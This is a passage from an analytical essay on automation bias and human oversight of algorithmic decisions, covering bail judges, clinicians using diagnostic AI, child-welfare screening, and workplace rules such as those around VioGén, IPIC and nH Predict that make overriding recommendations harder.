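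Some evidence favours giving advice early. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when given before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards. An early suggestion may bring to mind a disease the doctor would never have considered. Having doctors judge before they see the advice makes most sense where their own judgement is good enough to be worth protecting from its influence, and where a wrong answer would be hard to undo.

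### Being answerable for the decision

People may check automated advice more carefully if they expect to justify themselves. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that participants made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In an earlier experiment by the same group, telling professional pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may be because conscientious pilots tend both to feel accountable and to check carefully.

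In a newer, related experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for accurate answers and gave them immediate feedback, which made them better at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. Participants didn't have to defend their decisions, so the experiment tested the effect of rewarding accuracy rather than the fear of being questioned.

The effect of accountability depends heavily on which decisions people must justify. A doctor who must justify every decision has a reason to check the advice. If she must justify only her overrides, accepting the advice is easier than rejecting it, and accountability could make automation bias worse.

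### Giving advice only where it helps

Designers can also change the advice itself. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) argue that the recommendations that are most accurate on their own may not lead to the best human decisions, and that an algorithm should concentrate on the cases where people need help.

In the experiment, 1,083 people each made hiring decisions about 25 imaginary applicants. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type, from A to E. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60 percent of the sales applicants and 40 percent of the communications applicants. Someone who made the best possible use of either piece of information alone would be right 76 percent of the time.

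The designs led to opposite advice about type E applicants. At least half of these applicants were good, but only because the engineers among them were. An algorithm built to be as accurate as possible by itself therefore recommended hiring type E applicants. A "complementary" algorithm left engineers out of its calculations, since participants could already judge them, and recommended rejecting type E applicants. This was bad advice about the engineers, but participants had good reason to ignore it in those cases.

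| Recommendations | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Most accurate on their own | 76.2% |
| Most accurate on their own, but withheld in unclear cases | 78.8% |
| Complementary | 81.6% |
| Complementary, but withheld in unclear cases | 80.1% |

Advice that was less accurate by itself led to better decisions because people overrode it in the right cases. The last design should have been best in theory, but it was also the most complicated, which McLaughlin and Spiess suspect made it less effective.

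The result depends on people knowing what the algorithm leaves out. Of the 961 participants who received recommendations, 376 got at least one question about their algorithm wrong, and among them the differences between designs were mostly insignificant. Anyone who blindly followed the complementary algorithm would have rejected good engineers. A hospital that used this approach with doctors prone to automation bias could make their decisions worse.

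Real designers also don't know exactly what their users know. McLaughlin and Spiess propose training the algorithm on people's unaided decisions, so that it learns where people tend to go wrong and recommends something different in those cases. An employer would have to collect those decisions before introducing the system, or keep some staff working without it.

A simpler approach is for the system to withhold advice when its confidence is low. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* examined this in 2023 with chest X-rays of patients who might have a severe lung condition. Physicians tended to be more accurate than the AI when its confidence was low, and less accurate than the AI when they were unsure themselves. Having the AI read each X-ray first and pass the uncertain ones to physicians gave better results than either achieved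 alone.

Withholding some advice affects how people treat the rest. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, compared an AI that advised on every personal finance decision with one that withheld some of its advice at random. The second AI's advice was no better, but people who considered themselves experts accepted more of it, apparently because weighing advice on every decision was tiring. People less confident in their expertise tended to accept less. All the advice was sound, so accepting more of it was an improvement. With a less reliable system, the same effect would lead confident users to accept more mistakes.

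### Better judgement or just less trust

A measure can make people more or less trusting without making them better at spotting mistakes. Written explanations made laypeople trust both right and wrong advice about moles more, and visible agreement had the same effect with car prices. Mishra and colleagues cite a study in which people relied less on an AI when a second opinion disagreed with it, whether or not the AI was right. They also cite work on cognitive forcing, which makes people think more before they can accept advice. It reduces over-reliance but takes more effort, and the reduction alone doesn't show that people have become better at telling good advice from bad.

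The best evidence that people can tell good advice from bad comes from Shaw and Nave's paid participants and from the complementary hiring advice. People could compare the advice with immediate results in the first experiment and with certain knowledge about engineers in the second. Mishra and colleagues cite another example, in which inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on wrong answers specifically. Readers can notice a contradiction without knowing the right answer. An explanation is therefore more useful if it makes claims that the operator can check against the patient or the file.

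Qazi's coloured light may also help doctors tell sound advice from unsound advice, but that depends on how they did on the cases where the advice was sound. Asking people for their own judgement before showing them the advice seems to reduce deference, but so far has had no clear effect on accuracy. It is still worth trying because it gives hospitals a record of first judgements, which they need to measure over-reliance.

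## Whether human overrides improve decisions

Once a hospital has a record of first judgements, it can count how often its doctors were right when they overruled the software. Researchers have compared experts with formulas for about a century, and the experts have seldom done better. These comparisons are the best argument for putting a heavy burden of proof on anyone who wants to override a system.

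### Experts and formulas

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether a specialist or a statistical rule, given the same information, better predicts the answer to questions with a few possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will break parole. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, returns to Meehl's earliest example, a study of parole in Illinois by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. Burgess listed 21 factors, such as whether a man had ever held a job, and gave each man a point for every factor in his favour. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

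Burgess also compared his points with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists, using the records of 1,000 men. Predictions that a man would keep to his parole were right 85 percent of the time for the first psychiatrist, 80 percent for the second and 86 percent for the points. Predictions of a violation were right 30 percent of the time for the first psychiatrist and 51 percent for both the second and the points. The psychiatrists could answer "uncertain", whereas the points gave a prediction for everyone.

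Later research has mostly had similar results, with experts often matching formulas but rarely beating them. According to Recht's summary of a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues, the formula was better by about five percentage points or more in 46 percent of 136 comparisons, the clinicians were clearly better in under 6 percent, and there was little difference in the rest. A 2006 meta-analysis of 48 comparisons favoured the formula in 52 percent and the clinicians in 10 percent.

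Recht thinks this is almost inevitable if everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average accuracy. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records and 70 of them will keep to their parole. A rule that predicts success for all of them is right 70 times. A psychiatrist who sees only those records and picks out ten prisoners as likely violators will on average be right about three of the ten and wrong about seven, so she will average 66 correct predictions out of 100.

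This shows that the best possible rule will beat the expert, but not that any particular formula will. Burgess's formula gave every factor the same weight, which is unlikely to be the best rule, so the fact that it matched or beat the psychiatrists is still informative. The argument also assumes that the future will resemble the past and that the expert has no information that the formula leaves out.

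### Too many broken legs

The second assumption does not hold in Meehl's example of the cinema-goer with a broken leg. The formula predicts that Professor Glotz will go to the cinema because he goes on 90 percent of Fridays, but it has no information about his leg. Meehl accepted that clinicians can notice such things, but he thought their guesses, like the formula's, should be judged by how often they turn out to be right.

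In a 1989 article in *Science*, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl argued that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, and so make more wrong changes than right ones. This can happen even to someone who never misses a real exception. Suppose an operator predicts whether Glotz will go to the cinema on each of 1,000 Fridays. The formula always predicts that he will, and it is right 900 times. On ten Fridays he has a broken leg, and she correctly predicts that he will stay at home. She also overrides the formula on 50 other Fridays because he has a cold or seems tired, but this makes no difference to him, and he goes on 45 of them. Her overrides gain 15 correct predictions and lose 45, so she is right only 870 times. Thirteen mistaken exceptions would have been enough to cancel out the ten real ones.

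People can nearly always think of a reason why a case is special. Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* describes a study at Tapestry, the fashion company that owns Coach and Kate Spade, where employees decided how much stock to send to each shop. For half of the decisions, they received recommendations from a simple formula, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, the recommendations came from a machine learning model that was harder to understand, which used 16 weeks of sales and accounted for promotions and holidays.

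Employees overruled the simple formula more often than the complicated model. In interviews, they told stories about why the formula had produced a particular number, and these stories persuaded them that they knew better. Where the two models performed about equally well, overruling the simple one led to more empty shelves and lower revenue. The employees also knew that colleagues had helped to develop the complicated model, so the formula's simplicity may not be the only reason they distrusted it. Some of their overrides may well have been right, since the formula averaged the last three weeks and couldn't account for an upcoming holiday.

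### Bail judges

Shops find out within weeks whether they sent too few handbags, but a bail judge who detains someone never learns whether that person would have come back to court. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found a way to estimate this for 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large American city between 2016 and 2020.

The city's algorithm adds up points for factors such as age, previous convictions and pending charges, then recommends release or detention. By law, the judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new offence. They overrode the algorithm in 18 percent of cases. They detained 12 percent of the people it recommended releasing, and released 54 percent of those it recommended detaining.

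Judging these overrides requires knowing how the algorithm would have done on its own. It would have released some people whom the judges detained, and nobody knows how those people would have behaved. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could therefore be anything from 0 percent, if all of those people would have reoffended, to 98 percent, if all of them would have behaved well.

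Angelova and colleagues narrowed this range by comparing judges. Cases go to whichever judge is on shift, so different judges get similar defendants, and some judges release nearly everyone. Suppose that 14 percent of the people released reoffend or miss court under judges who release 80 percent of defendants, and 14.5 percent do so under judges who release 90 percent. If that trend continues, the figure would be 15 percent under a judge who released everyone, or 15 out of 100 defendants. Judges who release 80 of those 100 see about 11 of the 15 among the people they release, so the other four must be among the 20 they detain.

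The researchers repeated this calculation for defendants below each risk score to find out how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had decided whom to release. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. A judge therefore counts as worse only if her choice of whom to release leads to more misconduct, not if she is simply more lenient than the algorithm.

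By this measure, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their decisions raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. An estimated 69 percent of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random, though this figure has a wide margin of error.

The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how risky the detained defendants were. The judges released 83 percent of defendants, and 15.9 percent of those reoffended or missed court. Angelova and colleagues estimate that the rate would have been 14.7 percent if the judges had released everyone. If both figures are right, only about 9 percent of the detained defendants would have reoffended or missed court, so the judges detained safer people than they released. But the 14.7 percent could easily be two points too high or too low. If the true rate were two points higher, about 20 percent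 of the detained defendants would have reoffended or missed court, and the judges would have detained slightly riskier people than they released.

The main result doesn't depend much on extending the line to 100 percent. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge, and allowed for the best and worst cases beyond that, at least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

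It may depend more on how this court works. The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant nothing. They had little chance to discover an unusual fact that the algorithm didn't account for. The study also counts people who could not afford their bail as detained, so some of the judges' errors may have been misjudgments of what defendants could afford. Judges who question defendants properly might do better.

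The other 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues compared the judges most likely to be in this group with the rest. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and treated the information it used in much the same way, but they differed in how they used information it lacked. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact was a strong predictor of misconduct. They were also more likely to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, such as a threat to a victim, which did predict misconduct.

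Weaker judges also reacted to unrelated cases. After a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, these judges' release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

### A faulty score in Allegheny County

The bail algorithm worked as its designers intended, but people who can override a system may be more useful when it breaks down. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied such a breakdown at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call screeners there decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, using records of the family's contact with public services. A technical fault caused some of those records to come through as zeros,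 so some of the scores screeners saw were too low and others were too high.

The researchers later recalculated the scores and checked what the screeners had done. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher, and around 30 percent of the others. They had seen the same range of scores in both groups, so they must have noticed the danger in some other way. Their suspicions seem to have been justified, since more than half of the families they investigated in this range whose scores were too low later received services, compared with 15 percent of the other families.

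Screeners were less good at resisting scores that were too high. The tool labelled the riskiest reports as mandatory investigations, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close one. Screeners still investigated 57 percent of the reports that had this label by mistake, compared with 66 percent of all reports that had it.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the screeners did so well because they could hear the call and look up the family's records themselves. Those records were correct even when the tool's inputs were not. The screeners had also learned the job before the tool existed, so it isn't clear that people hired later would do as well.

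The study compares the screeners' decisions with the score the tool should have shown, not with what later happened to every child. So it shows that people can often make up for a malfunction, but not that they can predict better than a working tool. This is compatible with the bail results, because an operator may do worse than a system that works and still be useful when it fails, as long as she has her own access to the facts.

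### Doctors and stronger models

The bail algorithm was a simple points system. Angelova and colleagues found that the judges did even worse against a modern machine learning model, which outperformed 95 percent of them. Medical software has also improved quickly. *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* cites a meta-analysis of 83 studies in which expert physicians scored 15.8 percent higher than the AI, but the studies tested older models such as GPT-4.

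In a study published in *Science* in April 2026, a preview version of OpenAI's o1 model diagnosed emergency patients more accurately than two doctors did. The model and the doctors worked from the written records of 76 patients in Boston, according to Smithsonian magazine. *OpenAI o1 model outperforms human doctors in ER diagnoses* (Shah, 2026) reports that in the early stages, the model's diagnosis was right or nearly right in 67 percent of cases and the doctors' in 50 to 55 percent. With fuller records, the model reached 82 percent and the doctors 70 to 79 percent, EBC News reports. The doctors could not see the patients, and an emergency room doctor would get most of the information the software lacks by seeing them.

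Newer systems have larger leads over doctors. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that Microsoft's system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (International Business Times UK, 2026) notes that this comparison also took place in a simulation.

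As a system becomes more accurate, an operator whose own accuracy stays the same should be right in a smaller share of her disagreements with it. The table shows that share for yes-or-no questions, assuming that her errors and the system's are independent.

| System's accuracy | Operator who is right 70% of the time | Operator who is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 61% | 86% |
| 80% | 37% | 69% |
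| 90% | 21% | 50% |
| 95% | 11% | 32% |
| 99% | 2% | 8% |

A doctor who is right 90 percent of the time will usually be right when she disagrees with a system that is right 80 percent of the time. If the hospital replaces it with one that is right 95 percent of the time, she will be wrong in about two out of three disagreements, though her own accuracy hasn't changed. If she and the system tend to find the same cases hard, she will be wrong in an even larger share of them.

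Doctors don't seem to have adjusted to using language models. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those with access to a language model scored 76 percent, and those without it scored 74 percent. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without access.

The gap between AI alone and clinicians using AI persisted with a stronger model. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave 97 clinicians, most of them kidney specialists, a set of difficult cases. Clinicians without AI included the right diagnosis in their top three 37.2 percent of the time, compared with 57.5 percent for those who saw GPT-5's suggestions and 77.1 percent for GPT-5 alone.

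In 178 cases, a clinician's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. The clinicians corrected 85 of these answers and left 93 wrong. They changed only one of their 69 correct first answers to a wrong one after a wrong suggestion. Even if GPT-5 had been wrong in all 68 cases where they kept a correct answer, the clinicians would have been right in only 42 percent of the cases where they rejected its suggestion and one of the two was right. The true figure is probably much lower, because GPT-5 must have agreed with many of those correct answers.

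Chanda, Wies and colleagues published enough detail for a direct calculation in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). They asked 46 physicians working in dermatology 16 questions each, then showed them answers with citations from a system called CORA and let them revise their own. CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout, which is not a leading model. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

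In 219 cases, only one side was right to begin with, CORA in 171 and the physician in 48. The physicians rejected CORA's answer in 92 of these cases and were right to do so in 31, about a third. If they had accepted every answer from CORA, they would have been right about 87 percent of the time overall.

The physicians also rated whether CORA's citations supported its answers, and they rejected answers more often when they found no support. But in the 75 cases where the physician found no supporting citation and only one of CORA and the physician was right, CORA was right in 50. If all mistakes are equally bad, the lack of a supporting citation was a reason to look again, but not enough to justify an override.

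Doctors in these trials had little chance to find a "broken leg", a decisive fact the model lacked, because the model read all the same information about the patient. The trials were close to Meehl's original test, in which both sides have the same information. Medical Economics has suggested that physicians who oversee AI might make care worse. The trials support that for doctors who reread the same notes and disagree with the model, but they provide little evidence about doctors who have examined the patient.

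The pattern extends beyond medicine. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were more accurate than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was more accurate. As models improve, the AI will be more accurate than the people in more workplaces.

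### Using an operator's record

An institution can measure override accuracy, the share of an operator's overrides that turn out to be right. If all mistakes are equally bad, her overrides help when more than half are right. Otherwise, the required share follows from the treatment threshold. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, overrides that dismiss a flag need to be right at least 95 percent of the time, while overrides that act on a patient the system has cleared need to be right only 5 percent of the time. A hospital that pooled the two kinds could easily judge a careful doctor to be reckless.

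The better an operator's record, the lighter their burden of proof should be. Angelova and colleagues' results suggest that a judge's record helps predict her later performance. When a judge's record in the first half of her cases predicted a misconduct rate one point worse than the algorithm's, her rate in the second half was 0.69 points worse on average. Years of experience did not predict which judges did well, so seniority is a poor substitute for a record. How often judges overrode the algorithm did not predict this either, so a manager can't identify bad overriders by counting overrides.

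Individual judges' records are noisy, though. The average judge in the study heard about 600 cases and released about 500 people. At that sample size, luck typically moves the misconduct rate among the people a judge releases by about 1.6 points in either direction, not much less than the 2.4 points by which the average judge trailed the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues say that most of their estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to rely on. A court or hospital should therefore treat a short record as weak evidence and assume a newcomer is about as good as her colleagues. It should also start a new record when it installs a better model, because overrides that used to be right more often than not may no longer be.

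Whether an override is justified also depends on what the operator knows about the case. If she cites a specific fact that the system lacked or got wrong, such as a family record that came through as a zero, somebody can check it, and her past record hardly matters. If she has the same facts as the system but weighs them differently, a century of research suggests that the system will usually be more accurate, so she needs an unusually good record to justify an override. Some courts ask judges for reasons when they depart from a recommendation, which is useful if the reasons show whether the judge has new information or is only weighing the same facts differently.

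People affected by a decision have no record of overrides to cite, but they can often raise something that can be checked. Sarah Wysocki suspected tampering, for example, and the district could have investigated it without trusting her judgement.

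## Workplace rules that make disagreement harder than agreement

An operator with good evidence against an output may still accept it because overriding it is harder or riskier for her. In *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You*, the Wall Street Journal (2023) described Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, whose patient was flagged for sepsis by software. Beebe was sure the alert was wrong because the patient had leukaemia, which can cause similar blood results. She needed a doctor's approval to override the alert but not to follow it, and she said she could face discipline if she overrode it and turned out to be mistaken. She followed the protocol and drew the patient's blood.

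Employers can also set a target for agreement. The insurer UnitedHealth has used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients will need nursing home care after leaving hospital. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers at a UnitedHealth subsidiary, naviHealth, had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 percent of the program's projections. On a 20-day stay, 1 percent is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average, a case manager could give one patient extra days only by shortening another patient's stay.

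UnitedHealth denies that it uses nH Predict to decide coverage. It describes the program as a guide to the care a patient may need, and says that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria. Patients' families sued in November 2023. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several of their claims but allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed. The judge did not decide whether the target existed.

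### Blame and paperwork

Two things made it harder for Beebe to disagree. She had to spend time finding a doctor whether or not she was right, and she risked discipline if she was wrong. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models the second, using the example of a judge who can detain a defendant, which is the safe choice, or release him, which is the risky one.

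Let c₁ be the harm of detaining someone who would have behaved well, and c₂ the harm of releasing someone who goes on to reoffend or miss court. A judge who cares only about these harms should release anyone whose risk is no higher than c₁ / (c₁ + c₂), which is the threshold formula from earlier. McLaughlin and Spiess then add an extra loss, Δ, which the judge feels if she releases someone against a recommendation to detain and it goes badly. The highest risk at which she will release him falls to:

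c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ)

An extra loss for mistakenly detaining someone against a recommendation to release has the opposite effect. In the table, a mistaken release counts as four times as harmful as a mistaken detention.

| Recommendation | Extra loss if a departure goes wrong | Highest risk at which the judge releases |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 20% |
| Detain | 5 units | 10% |
| Release | 1 unit | 33% |

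These risks already reflect whatever the judge has learned from the recommendation. If the algorithm recommends detention and she still puts a defendant's risk at 15 percent, she should release him, but fear of blame leads her to detain him. Her loss from a mistaken release has risen from four units to nine, so she demands evidence for release that is 2.25 times as strong, measured by likelihood ratio, as the harms justify.

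Paperwork can be a greater obstacle than blame. If the judge minds filling in an override form as much as half a unit of harm, she will release against the recommendation only when the risk is 10 percent or less, the same threshold as with five units of blame. If she minds it as much as a whole unit, she will never override a recommendation to detain, even when she is certain that the defendant is harmless. Strong evidence reduces her fear of blame but not the effort of filling in the form.

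McLaughlin and Spiess assume, but do not measure, an extra loss from departing from advice. They expect it because departing may trigger an audit or a backlash, and because psychologists have found that people mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains. Here, people would count losses relative to the recommendation. If the extra loss exists, an algorithm should recommend an action less often when people are afraid to depart from it, and should sometimes answer "don't know". In the model, withholding advice in borderline cases can help even though it discards information, because it leaves the judge free to use what she knows.

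### Bail judges in Kentucky

The effects of blame and information are hard to separate because a new algorithm usually brings predictions and recommendations together. Kentucky introduced them separately. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses this separation to study about 131,000 bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013.

Throughout that period, the state scored defendants with the same checklist, mostly about their criminal history. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*, 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. A court officer described the case to the judge by telephone and could mention the risk level. The judge decided within a few minutes. In June 2011 a new state law began recommending that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring them to post money. It made no recommendation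 about high-risk defendants.

The recommendation raised the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants whom judges released without money bail by about 15 percentage points, from a base of about 30 percent. The judges already knew the risk level, so the recommendation did more than inform them.

Some of that rise may have occurred because the law also required officers to tell judges the risk level, which had previously been optional. Albright estimated how often judges had already been using it by looking at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. In Albright's slides, the jump in lenient decisions at that boundary was 6.7 percentage points before the law and 8.3 afterwards. This suggests that judges had already been using the risk level in about 81 percent of cases (6.7 ÷ 8.3).

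The recommendation stops at the boundary between moderate and high risk. The jump in lenient decisions there grew from 6.1 to 13.7 points after the law, an increase of 7.6. If judges were ignoring the label in 19 percent of cases before the law, the fact that they started using it can explain at most about 1.4 of those points, which leaves at least 6.2 for the recommendation itself. Albright's own estimate is that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent among defendants near this boundary. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 points for people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors, whom judges could have recognised as low risk without an algorithm.

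Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made a mistake less damaging to the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can say that she followed the state's advice. In Milwaukee, by contrast, a man released on low bail killed someone, and a prosecutor faced calls for removal partly because the bail did not match the man's risk assessment.

The study infers this lower penalty from the judges' decisions, and other explanations are possible. The recommendation came from the state legislature, so some judges may have followed it out of respect for the lawmakers' wishes. A hospital software vendor's advice wouldn't carry that authority. But evidence from elections also suggests that judges follow recommendations to avoid blame. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations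 to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards. The number of defendants who reoffended or missed court changed little, so the extra deference did not noticeably protect the public.

Judges could easily override the Kentucky recommendation by saying a few words to the officer on the telephone, such as "flight risk", and many did. The law recommended leniency in about 90 percent of cases, but afterwards judges granted it to only 46 percent of white defendants and 37 percent of Black defendants. So a recommendation can change many decisions even when people override it more than half the time. The Kentucky recommendation may also have protected judges more in some places than in others, since judges who saw more Black defendants responded to it less.

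Researchers found in a 2018 brief for the American Constitution Society that reforms like this had little or no effect on incarceration in Kentucky and Virginia, and that judges varied widely in how closely they followed the advice. This is compatible with Albright's result, which concerns the first bail decision, not the number of people in jail.

### Explaining only the rejections

Britain's Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which migrants' cases officials should act on next. *Automating the hostile environment*, published by the campaign group Privacy International in October 2024 after a year of freedom of information requests, describes the tool's training materials. Officials must explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. They also have less time to change an acceptance than a rejection.

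Privacy International argues that officials with targets and a backlog will accept recommendations because it is less work. But in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by Britain's information regulator on what the Home Office had to disclose, the department says that there are no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and that it encourages staff to reject any they consider inappropriate. Accepting a recommendation doesn't trigger the action, which an official still has to enter in a separate casework system. If that takes as long as explaining a rejection, accepting and rejecting may involve similar amounts of work.

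Privacy International and the Home Office also disagree about what the tool does. Privacy International found references to deportations and immigration bail conditions in the training materials. The Home Office says that IPIC only suggests which case to look at next, and the regulator accepted this. Neither side reports how often officials accept incorrect recommendations, which is the figure that would help most.

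There is a decent argument for asking people to explain why they reject a recommendation, because the explanations can show developers where a tool fails. But when an official accepts a recommendation without giving reasons, the migrant has no stated reasons to dispute. Privacy International's later complaint to the regulator quoted a group representing migrants in such cases as saying that officials sometimes do this. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the Open Rights Group, still describes IPIC as opaque two years after the first disclosures.

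The Home Office could require the same paperwork for accepting a recommendation as for rejecting one, without adding to the total. If officials reject 50 of every 1,000 recommendations, they write 50 explanations. They could instead explain 50 decisions chosen at random from all 1,000, so that rejecting a recommendation would involve no more writing than accepting it. The developers would then receive only two or three explanations of rejections, so they might need to ask for a few more.

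### When staff almost never override

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again after she reports him. According to Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), an officer records whether each of 35 warning signs is present. The system then adds up their weights and assigns one of five risk levels, which determines how much protection the woman receives. Under the rules Eticas examined, officers could raise the level but not lower it.

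That rule is sensible if failing to protect a woman in danger is much worse than protecting one who would have been safe. But raising a woman's risk level creates more work for the police. They had to reassess low-risk cases every 60 days and high-risk cases every seven, so moving a case from low to high risk meant more than eight times as many reviews. The designers had also based the boundaries between levels partly on the resources available for protection.

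Eticas, citing a 2014 thesis, reports that officers kept the system's score in 95 percent of cases. Officials gave about the same figure ten years later, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Eticas concludes that officers see the score as more than a recommendation and are relying on it in place of their own judgement.

The acceptance rate alone doesn't show how many wrong scores officers leave in place. Suppose officers at each of two police stations accept 95 of 100 scores and correct the other five, all of which were wrong. If six scores were wrong at the first station and 30 at the second, one error remains at the first and 25 at the second.

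The women's later outcomes are also hard to interpret. The Star reports that about 8 percent of women whom the system rated at negligible risk, and 14 percent of those at low risk, later reported further harm. A judicial review examined 98 killings of women whom police had assessed, and the system had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. The system therefore missed serious danger in many cases, but we can't tell from these figures whether officers had evidence of that danger and ignored it.

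The scores still had some predictive value. In 2021 about 87 percent of active cases were at the two lowest levels, and 56 percent of the killings in the review were in cases at those levels. If that year was typical, a woman at one of the higher levels was roughly five times as likely to be killed as a woman at the lowest two, even though she was getting more protection. The comparison is crude because the killings happened over many years and the caseload figure is from only one.

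Eticas has better evidence of undue deference in research suggesting that officers relied more on the automated scores when the pandemic increased their workload. The extra work would not have made the scores more accurate, although the mix of cases may also have changed. In the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*, an expert says that there are no good answers about how officers use the tool. Spain has since replaced the rules that Eticas examined. The Ministry of the Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) introduced a new version, VioGén-2, from 30 June 2025, after police had carried out more than seven million assessments.

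Clerks at Polish job centres overrode the computer even less often. From 2014, a computer sorted unemployed people into three profiles using their answers to 24 questions, and the profile determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015), a report for the Panoptykon Foundation, found that they did so in 0.58 percent of cases. The reasons included lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective.

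These reasons are stronger evidence than the percentage, because two of them have nothing to do with whether the profile was right. But the 0.58 percent figure may understate how often clerks disagreed, because a clerk could influence the profile by how she recorded a client's answers, and the computer would not have counted that as an override. Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it.

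An employer who wants to know whether staff defer too much could take a random sample of accepted outputs and ask experienced colleagues to judge the same cases without seeing the system's recommendations. If the colleagues often reach different and better answers, staff are accepting too much. This takes far more work than counting overrides, but it would distinguish the two imaginary police stations.

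### When an obstacle is worth having

Some alerts should be harder to dismiss, because people override them too easily. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 percent of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were probably unhelpful, but a clinician who clicks through dozens of useless warnings may also dismiss an important one.

Strom and colleagues (2010) tested a much stronger obstacle in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*. The blood thinner warfarin can cause dangerous bleeding when a patient also takes a common antibiotic, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to two groups. The computer all but blocked one group's attempts to prescribe the two drugs together, while the other group had the hospitals' usual arrangements.

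Clinicians dropped the order after 57 percent of the near-blocking alerts (111 of 194), compared with 13.5 percent of equivalent occasions in the other group. But the alert delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs, and the trial's ethics review board stopped the trial early.

At the other group's rate, clinicians would have given up about 26 of the 194 orders, so the block prevented roughly 85 more. The trial was not designed to measure how many of those 85 patients would have bled or how dangerous the four delays were, so its results don't settle whether the block was worth the delays. Clinical software has changed a lot since 2010, but a block still stops prescribers who have a good reason along with careless ones.

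The effect of making alerts harder to dismiss depends heavily on how often the alerts are right. Suppose clinicians normally dismiss 60 percent of correct alerts and 80 percent of wrong ones, and an obstacle lowers these figures to 20 and 40 percent.

| Correct alerts per 100 | Extra correct alerts obeyed | Extra wrong alerts obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 38 | 2 |
| 50 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 8 | 32 |

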